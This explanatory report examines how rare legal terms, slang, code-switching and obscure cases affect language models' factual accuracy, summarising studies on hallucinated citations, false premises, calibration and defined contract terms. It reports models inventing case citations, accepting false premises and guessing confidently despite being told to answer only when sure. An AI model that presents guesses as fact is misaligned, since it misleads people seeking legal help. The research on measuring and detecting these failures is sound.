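# How rare legal vocabulary, slang and code-switching affect the factual accuracy of language models, and how to find where accuracy fails

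## Rare wording, rare facts and confident errors

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, again and again, the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a vast body of text and picks up a great many facts along the way, which is why people use such models to look things up. People do not all ask in the same English, though. Here is one question about the law of England, put four ways:

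- Plain English: "In England, how many years do I have to sue someone who broke an ordinary contract with me?"
- Technical legal English: "What limitation period governs an action founded on simple contract in England and Wales?"
- Slang: "Bloke in England stiffed me on a contract. How long have I got to drag him to court?"
- Spanish and English together: "Oye, if someone breaks un contrato conmigo en Inglaterra, how many years tengo para demandarlo?"

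The answer to every version is six years, and someone who knows the rule and understands the wording will say so. A language model may answer the plain version correctly but give a wrong answer, just as confidently, to the slang version or the one that code-switches (uses two or more languages in one sentence or conversation). The evidence is mixed on how often that happens and with which kinds of wording.

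The four versions are matched questions, meaning that they differ in wording but have the same correct answer. Such sets are tricky to write. For example, lawyers use "simple contract" to mean a contract that is not a deed. The limitation period for a deed is twelve years, so the slang version strictly needs a few more words to rule out a deed.

### Three places where an answer can fail

Suppose the model answers the slang version with "It usually takes about a year." It has misread "how long have I got" as a question about how long lawsuits last. The model may have learned the six-year rule, and might well give it in response to the plain version.

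A model can also parse the question correctly but lack the fact, in which case rewording the question will not help much. The model should then abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know, as in "I'm not sure what the period is in England, so check with a solicitor."

The worst case for the person asking is when the model lacks the fact but answers anyway, for example with an unhedged "five years". Five years is the usual period in Scotland, so the answer will look right to someone who half-remembers it. This is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. It is also a confident error, a wrong answer given without hedging or with high stated or measured confidence. A misreading can also produce a confident error, so the tone of a wrong answer does not show whether the model misread the question or lacked the fact.

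*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a model guessing despite being told not to. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

One way to isolate this failure is to ask about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 fake terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, and removed any that appeared in a very large collection of text. The legal ones include "contempt bonis" and "reversion nullius", which can seem plausible to readers who don't know Latin. Since there is no fact to know, they count any response other than an abstention as a hallucination. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether an invented technical term existed, it wrongly accepted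 the term in 2.8% of cases. When they asked what such a term meant, it gave an answer in 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better. The gap is hard to attribute to missing knowledge, because the terms were equally unknown in both tests, but the wording of the second question assumes that the term exists.

Specialist training did not stop a model from answering questions about invented legal terms. SaulLM-7B, a small model adapted for law, answered 90% of them, compared with 64% for its general-purpose counterpart. Abstentions can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 17% contained a false claim about a related concept.

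Readers cannot be counted on to catch these errors. Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that fluent legal prose discourages people from checking it, and that less expert readers detect fewer hallucinations. These claims are argued rather than measured, but they fit the case of a lay person asking about a contract.

### What a single accuracy score hides

Give two models the same 100 questions. One gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 50. The other gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Both score 40% for accuracy, though most people would much rather consult the cautious one. The arithmetic that separates them is simple, and *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) sets it out. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions:

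- overall accuracy = c / (c + i + a)
- accuracy among attempted questions = c / (c + i)

When it does answer, the cautious model is right 80% of the time and the guesser 40%.

Real models differ in much the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 expert-level questions from six fields, including law. The models had no search tools and were instructed to answer only when confident. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. The benchmark defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Out of every 100 questions, Grok 4 therefore got about 39 wrong and GPT-5 about 49.

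Newer models know more, and some guess far less. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* rankings for accuracy, with 57% at its highest setting and 56% at the one below, where its hallucination rate was still about 86%. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the revised question set Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Confident guessing is therefore not inherent to language models, but it is still common. *Jais 3* (2026), a developer's report on a family of Arabic-centric models, tested factual recall in Arabic and English and found that most of the open models it used for comparison, and two of the three frontier ones, guessed at almost every question they could not answer.

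Kalai and colleagues attribute confident errors partly to how tests are scored. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, so developers who tune a model to such tests are tuning it to guess. Abstaining at the right times depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Measuring a language model's confidence is a separate problem.

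A response marked wrong may still be correct, because many tests require an exact match with a reference answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model passed before a round of specialist training and failed after it. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or wordiness of the response, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the 300. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination, since the list of accepted answers may lack a valid one. Code-switched questions are prone to this error because a grader looking for "six years" will reject the correct answer "seis años".

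### Rare wording and rare facts

Kalai's birthday is a rare fact, one that training text seldom states, however plainly the question is worded. Rare wording is an unusual way of asking about a fact, whether or not the fact itself is obscure. The legal version of the limitation question is an example, because many guides state the six-year rule and only the phrasing is unusual.

Rare wording and rare facts tend to occur together, because technical vocabulary is concentrated in obscure areas of law. A study that compared jargon-heavy questions about forgotten statutes with plain questions about famous ones would find a drop in accuracy, but could not show whether the wording or the facts caused it. Matched questions avoid this problem by varying the wording while keeping the fact the same.

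A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word usually has its own token, while a word the model has seldom seen is generally split into several. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D/EEP/SEE/K, and suggest this as one reason why, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the name. The model can still process a rare word, but it has to infer the meaning from the pieces (which also occur in unrelated words), the rest of the sentence, and the few uses in its training text. For a rare Latin term, that may be very little information. Slang often causes a different problem because the words are common but their usual sense is wrong, as when "sick" is praise.

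Researchers call input out-of-distribution when input of that kind was absent or uncommon in the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which is unlikely to appear in training data in that form and may lead some models to answer incorrectly. A code-switched sentence can be out-of-distribution even if the model was trained on enormous amounts of text in both languages.

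There is also a theoretical lower bound on errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant) should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nothing else the model has learned helps it rule out the other 364 dates. The bound holds for models that are roughly calibrated in a technical sense. It doesn't apply to a model that always says "I don't know", but such a model is useless.

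But strong models seem to fail more often because they can't recall a fact than because it was absent from their training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to just before the answer and had it complete the passage or answer a question about it. To check whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when answering directly and 11–12% even when they could reason at length first.

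Gemini 3 Pro had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but failed to recall it for that question.

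Calderon and colleagues also worded each question in two ways, one close to the Wikipedia sentence and one more natural, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical comparisons. This suggests that ordinary paraphrase does little harm. However, both phrasings were in standard English, so the result can't be assumed to hold for slang, dialect or code-switching.

Models also respond similarly to rare concepts and non-existent ones. Across eight models, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented concepts correlated much more strongly with abstention on rare real concepts (0.76) than with abstention on common ones (0.32). This comparison included no legal terms because none of theirs was rare enough, so the finding is based only on medical and scientific terms and names.

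### Recall, reading and multiple choice

The format of a factual accuracy test determines which failures it can reveal. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of frontier models, describes clear examples of two formats. SimpleQA Verified tests recall with 1,000 short questions that the model must answer from its training, without documents or tools. FACTS Grounding tests reading. In one item, the model receives a legal document about medical marijuana and must use only that document to say what the First Circuit (a US federal appeals court) concluded.

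In a reading test, a rare fact should be no obstacle because it is in the passage, but a model can still misread the question or the passage. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes between statements that contradict real-world facts, such as that Jeddah is the capital of Saudi Arabia, and statements that stray from a supplied text. A reading test judges answers against the supplied text, so a true statement can fail if the passage does not support it.

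Multiple choice is easier than recall because the model only has to pick the right answer from a list. Alansari and Luqman note that fabrication is less frequent when the options are fixed in advance. Blind guessing among four options also scores 25% on average, compared with close to zero on a recall test. Calderon and colleagues show that the question format can change whether a model appears to know a fact. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it ran backwards. For example, if the text names a band and then the club where it played its first gig, the backward question names the club and asks for the band. When given answer options, none of the 13 models did appreciably worse on the backward questions.

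Research on legal vocabulary, slang and code-switching uses all of these formats, and a score of 80% in one is not equivalent to 80% in another. Comparing two wordings within one test is safer. Even then, multiple choice can make a model look less sensitive to wording than it is, because a score of 60% on four-option questions can fall only 35 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing.

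### Percentage points and relative losses

Papers report falls in accuracy either in percentage points or as a share of the starting score, called the relative loss. A fall from 40% to 36% is a loss of 4 percentage points and a relative loss of 10%. The same 4 points would be a relative loss of 5% from a start of 80%, and of 40% from a start of 10%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 84.6% on popular facts to 63.3% on rare ones, a loss of 21.3 points, or about 25% in relative terms.

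A small fall in accuracy near the top of the scale can matter more than it appears to from either figure. A model that goes from 95% to 91% has lost 4 points, but its errors have nearly doubled, from 5 in 100 to 9. A statement that accuracy "fell by 10%" is ambiguous unless the paper gives both scores, since from a start of 40% it could mean a fall to 36% or to 30%.

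## Obscure court cases and how often models invent them

Court decisions are a convenient way to study rare facts. Textbooks and newspapers discuss a few landmark cases at length, while most decisions get little attention from anyone but the parties, yet official records give the court, judge and date for all of them. American lawyers cite a decision by the volume and page where it was published. For example, 995 F.2d 348 begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. A model trained on thousands of these citations can easily produce another one, whether or not it leads to the right case.

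In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) conducted the first large survey of these errors. They drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the Courts of Appeals below it, and the District Courts, where most federal cases start. They then put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models answered from their training alone, without searching a legal database. All four date from 2023 and newer models have long since replaced them, so the error rates are out of date, though the patterns in the errors have held up better.

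### Fourteen kinds of question

The easiest questions need only what is printed at the top of a decision: whether the case exists, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones need the text of the decision, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's ruling. The hardest include identifying the central holding, the legal principle the case stands for.

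For nine of the fourteen kinds of question, Dahl and colleagues could compare the answers with existing records. Those records do not give reference answers for holdings, so for holdings and four other kinds they asked the model the same question twice, with some randomness switched on, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. Contradictory answers cannot both be right, so a contradiction proves an error. The method misses mistakes that the model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, later checked 300 of the holdings by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct, an error rate of 86%.

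Across the nine kinds with recorded answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses, or *i* / (*c* + *i* + *a*) in the previous section's notation, so it is not comparable with the *AA-Omniscience* rate. A model can lower it by abstaining.

GPT-4's results on five of the questions show how much the rate depends on what is asked. The figures for holdings are minimums.

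| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of Appeals | District Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is its central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The first row is a weak test because all the cases were real, so a model that always answered yes would score perfectly. GPT-3.5 almost always answered yes. When the prompt included three worked examples, Llama 2 answered that none of the cases existed.

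GPT-4 did about as well as guessing even on some yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed, it was wrong 45% of the time for the Supreme Court and 50% of the time for the Courts of Appeals.

Dahl and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt made no substantial difference overall, but their figures contain a large exception. When asked for a quotation from a Courts of Appeals decision, GPT-4 hallucinated 0.1% of the time without examples and 64% of the time with three. Without examples, the model probably declined to quote, and adding them led it to try. If so, the examples made GPT-4 more likely to guess without changing its knowledge of the cases.

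### Court level, region, year and prominence

Across all the models and the nine checkable kinds of question combined, errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the District Courts. Part of this pattern comes from the questions themselves. A Supreme Court citation identifies the court, because the *U.S. Reports* publish only that court's decisions, but there are 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, so random guessing would be less accurate at each lower level. GPT-4's citation errors show the opposite pattern, perhaps because it abstained more often on lower-court cases. Questions about holdings are better evidence because there is no short list of answers to guess from, but they cover only 100 cases at each level. That is enough to separate the Supreme Court from the lower courts but too few to rank the lower courts against each other.

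The region of the court mattered too. Among appeals decisions from 1982 onwards, the models did best on the circuits that cover California, New York, Pennsylvania and Maine, and tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. They did worst of all on the D.C. Circuit, even though lawyers generally regard it as the most influential appeals court.

Among Supreme Court cases, the models made the most errors on the oldest and newest and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. People may have stopped discussing the oldest cases, and they have had little time to discuss the newest.

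Dahl and colleagues measured prominence directly with PageRank, a method devised to rank web pages. Roughly speaking, every case starts with the same score, which is divided equally among the cases it cites. After many rounds the scores settle, with the highest going to cases that many others cite, especially when those others are often cited themselves.

Models made fewer errors on more prominent Supreme Court cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, errors fell much faster with prominence above about the 90th percentile than below it, so moderate prominence improved accuracy only a little. Llama 2 showed no such change. A test meant to find where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable therefore needs many cases both above and below that point.

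### False premises and misplaced confidence

People new to an area of law often ask questions based on false premises. Dahl and colleagues tested how models respond to such questions by asking about a dissent from a judge who had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled. They counted any response that accepted the premise as a hallucination.

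GPT-4 described the imaginary dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals cases, and supplied a year for the imaginary overruling 53% of the time. GPT-3.5 was better on Supreme Court dissents (34%) and worse on overrulings (82%). PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 almost never accepted either one (0% to 3%), but often because it claimed that the real case or judge did not exist, which the scoring counted as a success. False-premise results need to be read alongside results from a test with true premises, because otherwise a model that denies everything will score best.

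To test calibration, the researchers sampled ten more responses for each answer and treated the share that agreed with the original as the model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten on a group of questions, but only half of its answers are right. Its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 50%, a gap of 40 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps across groups of answers with different levels of confidence.

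Calibration error was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2, and all four models were overconfident. PaLM 2 had the lowest error even though it was wrong more often than GPT-4, because its answers varied more from one try to the next, as they should when a model is guessing. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes but repeated them more consistently.

### Why models know so little about obscure cases

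The most likely explanation is that training text rarely mentions obscure cases. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kandpal and others, who found that models hallucinate more about things that appear less often in their training data. Kandpal's group called this a difficulty with "long-tail knowledge". In case law, the long tail is the large number of cases that people rarely write about, as opposed to the few famous ones.

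The lower bound that Kalai and colleagues derived for birthdays should also apply to citations, because volume and page numbers are just as arbitrary. In an invented example, the training text contains 1,000 case citations. Five landmark cases account for 800 of them, at 160 each, and 200 other cases are cited once each.

- Share of mentions that are one-offs: 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- Share of cases mentioned only once: 200 / 205 = 98%

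If 20% of the case mentions in the training text are of cases mentioned only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will be of a case that has not appeared at all. A model cannot have learned the citation of a case that was not in its training text. So if people ask about cases in the same proportions as the training text mentions them, a base model will probably get at least about 20% of the citations wrong.

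The second figure means that a sample giving every case the same chance of selection will consist almost entirely of obscure cases. Dahl and colleagues sampled in much this way within each year and region, which helps explain error rates as high as 58% and 88%. A student asking the same models about landmark cases would have seen far fewer errors. Models can also get a case wrong even when their training text mentions it, because they often fail to recall facts they have stored.

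Rarity explains why a model lacks the answer, but the argument about grading better explains why it answers anyway. On a question about which of nine sitting justices wrote an opinion, the usual grading gives a blind guess 1/9 of a point on average, or 0.11, and gives abstaining zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 1/9 − 8/9, or −0.78, and abstaining would be better. The wrong answers to this question do look like guesses. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice McLean.

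### The same question in different places

Developers of the leading models don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often it mentions a given law. The next best method is to ask the same question about different places.

Curran and colleagues took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, on family, housing, work, crime and traffic, and removed details that tied them to one location. They then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to answer it and summarise a supporting law. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual laws and found hallucinations in 45% of the responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

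The lawyers marked strictly. When one model correctly said that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return a deposit but cited the wrong subsection, they counted it as a minor hallucination. The rates for major hallucinations alone were 24%, 37% and 46%, so the order stays the same and the gaps grow.

Frequency is a plausible reason, but the evidence for it is weak. Curran and colleagues suggest that California, with 39 million people, generates more legal writing than New South Wales, with 8 million. But England and Wales has around 60 million, and London came second to Los Angeles. California also collects its law in a few large codes. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, so choosing the right one may have been easier for Los Angeles. However, they cited fewer laws for Sydney (62) than for London, yet did worst on Sydney.

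A comparison within Australia is more persuasive. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of the responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, and in all 32 responses that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which covers only New South Wales.

Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, found a much larger gap between the European Union's GDPR, which people write about constantly, and Saudi Arabia's newer and less discussed data protection law. In July 2026 she asked three freely available models which article governed a given matter, and allowed "unsure" as an answer. The models were right 94–100% of the time on the GDPR and 6.5–40% of the time on the Saudi law. Guessing can't explain this gap, because the Saudi law has fewer than half as many articles, so a random guess is more likely to be right. Asking in Arabic or English made no consistent difference.

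The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1 for 91% of the citations they invented. The study was small, tested fairly modest models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B), and stopped at 372 of the 720 planned responses because of usage limits. These limitations hardly matter for the main result because the gap between the two laws is so wide, but they do matter for comparing the models.

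Stated confidence was thus a poor warning of error, but agreement between repeated answers may be a better one. Curran and colleagues asked every question ten times and kept the most common answer. Answers that recurred more often were less likely to be wrong, with a rank correlation of −0.89. This is compatible with the overconfidence in the 2023 models, because a model's confidence can be too high overall and still be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

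### Precedents and statutes in newer models

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models write 189 essay answers to questions from the 2021–2023 exams. A law graduate then checked every statute and precedent mentioned in the answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinations, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. This is consistent with frequency affecting accuracy, since a major code appears in far more texts than a typical court decision.

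For a third of the answers, the researchers had put the relevant statutes in the prompt, which surely helped more with statutes than with precedents. This can't explain the whole gap between the two, because by the study's own counts, the error rate for statutes in the remaining answers could have been at most about 25%. The pooled rates also mostly describe one model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, which produced about 80% of all the false mentions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, cited and invented less.

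Models do far better when they can choose which cases to cite. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no case or matched a case with a different name. One draft, for example, cited 995 F.2d 348 as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but that citation belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

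The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is more impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while GPT-4o made fewer errors even though it cited much less famous ones. GPT-4o therefore seems to have known more of the obscure cases. The later rise in invented cases shows that newer models do not always invent fewer.

The best models of late 2026 can be extremely reliable at citing statutes that exist. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law and invented none of them. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

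A model can cite a real section that is the wrong one for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared each model's citations with the sections the court had relied on, using a score that is 1 when the two lists match exactly and 0 when they share nothing. No model answering from memory scored above 0.60. The Japanese results suggest that statutes are easier than cases, so a perfect record on Thai sections does not imply a perfect record on obscure judgments.

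The form of the question still makes a large difference. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues adapted some of the 2024 question types to Colombian law and tested 15 models on them without internet access (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct.

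### Plain wording throughout

All these researchers asked about the law in fairly standard language, so their results show what happens when the fact is rare but are very little evidence about rare words. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people who describe their problem in lay terms, or start from a popular misconception, may get even more hallucinations. That is a reasonable guess, but the paper presents it as an assumption rather than a finding.

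The Reddit posts could have provided some evidence on this. Curran and colleagues rewrote them in a neutral third-person voice before testing, which made sense for comparing cities but removed the wording of the people who needed help. Testing each original post alongside its rewritten version, with the same city named in both, would give matched questions.

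## Legal terms with special or defined meanings

A question about a well-known legal rule can still contain a difficult word. The word may be rare, may be an everyday word with a technical sense in law, or may have a meaning that the parties chose for a single contract. These three kinds of word mislead language models in different ways.

"Rescission" is rare outside the law. *Sublanguage* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2021) gives a dictionary definition under which rescinding a contract makes it void from the start and returns both sides to their positions before the contract. Suppose a seller lied about a car's mileage and the buyer asks what rescission would get her. A model should answer that she returns the car and gets her money back. If it takes "rescission" to mean ordinary cancellation, it may tell her only that she can stop making payments.

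Latin maxims are also rare, and some of them look alike. *Nemo dat quod non habet* means that a seller can't pass on better ownership than he has, which is why someone who buys a stolen bicycle usually has to give it back. *Nemo debet bis vexari* means that nobody should face the same claim twice. A model that has seen few uses of either could explain one when asked about the other.

"Consideration" is a common word, but in contract law it means what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. Someone might ask, "My uncle thought about it for weeks and then promised me £5,000. Was there consideration?" Under English law the answer is no, because the uncle was to get nothing in return. Such a promise is generally not binding unless he makes it by deed. A model that applies the everyday sense of the word would answer yes. Current models have almost certainly learned the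 legal sense, since contract textbooks explain it, but they still have to recognise when it applies.

A contract can also define its own words. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit at the back, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. The distributor therefore does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when given only the reporting clause and right when also given the definition. More legal knowledge would not have helped the model, because the special meaning exists only in that contract.

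### Testing models without the definition

Wu and Xiao tested GPT-5.6 Terra, the newer GPT-6 Astra, and versions V4 and V4.1 of DeepSeek's Flash model, so their results are about as current as any available. Language models drafted the four-option multiple-choice questions and the reference answers from source documents. Each tested model answered the questions once without the relevant definition and once with it.

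The first test used 1,244 questions written by people to measure whether the models could apply a new meaning that the prompt gave to a word. GPT-6 Astra did so 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. So when the two OpenAI models go wrong without a definition, it is rarely because they can't apply one.

The main questions came from four sources. One was a vocabulary the researchers invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group, deciding beforehand what every word would mean. The others were CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts; the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities; and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange.

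The synthetic set gives the clearest comparison because it includes familiar words with new meanings, invented words, and familiar words with their usual meanings. These are the error rates on 456 questions without definitions:

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word, new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word, usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |
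| All questions | 28.5% | 18.2% |

Invented words caused fewer errors than familiar words with new meanings, even though an invented word is rarer than any real one. This is probably because the model has to work out an unknown word from the surrounding text, but tends to read a familiar word in its usual sense. The three groups contained different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But the differences are large, and the groups ranked in the same order for both models.

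These words came from trading and catering, so the percentages don't apply to legal terms. The error rate for real contracts was lower. Wu and Xiao estimate that, without the definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra would get 13.2% of their 6,529 contract questions wrong.

The Reddit results are weaker evidence that special meanings cause the errors. GPT-6 Astra was wrong almost as often on questions about ordinary words (14.3%) as on questions about glossary terms from the same communities (14.8%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a larger gap, with error rates of 23.5% and 34.3%. But many of the Reddit questions may not have had a single right answer. When two other models checked 20 of them against the sources, both supported the reference answer for only three.

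### Stable errors

Wu and Xiao call an error stable when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 synthetic questions with randomness switched off and found 229 errors. They then switched randomness on and collected ten more answers to each question. In 93 of the 229 cases (41%), all ten repeated the original wrong answer.

Choosing the most common of the ten answers corrected only 87 of the 229 errors. After this step, 65% of the errors on redefined familiar words remained, compared with 43% of the errors on words with their usual meaning.

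The 41% is less certain because in another 61 cases, all ten later answers were correct even though the original answer was wrong. A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten should normally also give it with randomness off, so the two runs may have differed in some other way.

Disagreement between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence were both poor predictors of error. The study measures each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both signals scored about 0.62 over all the synthetic questions. On redefined familiar words, disagreement scored 0.56 and stated confidence scored 0.46.

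Comparing repeated answers was a much better way to detect errors in Curran and colleagues' test on everyday legal problems, but the two results are probably compatible. Answers tend to vary when a model is guessing which statute applies. But if it takes "Trademarks" in its usual sense, that misreading produces the same mistake each time the question is repeated.

### How much a definition helps

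Giving DeepSeek V4 Flash the original definition raised its accuracy on the 761 synthetic questions from 70% to 97%. Wu and Xiao also tried a short explanation that a model drafted from the source, and one that DeepSeek wrote without seeing the source.

| Text given to the model | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% | – | – |
| Original definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
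| Explanation drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Asking the model to define its terms before answering hurt accuracy here almost as much as it helped. The model had learned only the usual meaning, so it could not explain the special one.

The gain from the original definition may be slightly inflated, because the correct option often shared words with the definition and the model could have matched those words. But accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1% with the original definition on the 180 questions where simple word-matching would not have picked out an option. On the same questions, it fell to 54.4% with the model's own explanation.

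Definitions helped less with real contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 1,500 contract questions, a sample that deliberately over-represented hard ones. Giving it the definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, fixing 163 of its 320 errors but turning 83 right answers into wrong ones. Some definitions depend on other parts of the contract. For example, one question required an exhibit that was blacked out in the published version.

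Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty test questions rather than from the model. Two models checked 20 of the contract questions, and both supported the reference answer for only 13, compared with 18 of 20 synthetic questions. One of the researchers then reviewed nine contract questions, several chosen because the checkers had disagreed, and judged six invalid or impossible to settle from the source. Removing the faulty questions barely changed how well the study could predict errors, but nobody has reviewed most of the other questions.

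The result also depends on how the questions are written. On a separate set of 671 contract questions built more directly around the definitions, giving the model the contract's exact words raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%. Accuracy with a paraphrase was 90.3%, so it is safer to give a model the original wording than a summary.

People who ask about a long contract often don't supply the relevant definition. They may use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents or passages for the model to use in its answer. When Wu and Xiao had several search methods fetch eight passages for each contract question, the relevant definition was among them 29% to 44% of the time. A search for passages about reporting trademark misuse can easily find the reporting clause and miss the definitions page. With the best search method, adding the definition of every defined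 term the system detected raised accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%.

It is unclear how often this affects ordinary users. The researchers wrote their questions to fall near the edges of definitions, where mistakes are most likely. When they added definitions to two existing contract tests, the scores hardly changed, moving by at most 0.3 points for finding particular clauses and 1.1 points for deciding whether a contract supports a given statement.

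### Using a small model to find hard questions

Testing a large model on thousands of questions is expensive, so Wu and Xiao looked for a cheap way to find the ones it was likely to get wrong. They used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, mainly the version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The small model reads a question without the definition and assigns a probability to each of the four options. The risk score is then:

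risk = 1 − probability of the correct option

If the small model gives the correct option a probability of 10%, the risk is 0.9. Calculating this risk requires the reference answer but no response from the large model.

The score predicted errors much better than the models' own confidence did. On the synthetic questions, its AUROC was 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 0.81 for GPT-6 Astra. For DeepSeek's errors, the AUROC rose from 0.70 with the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion parameters, to 0.87 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

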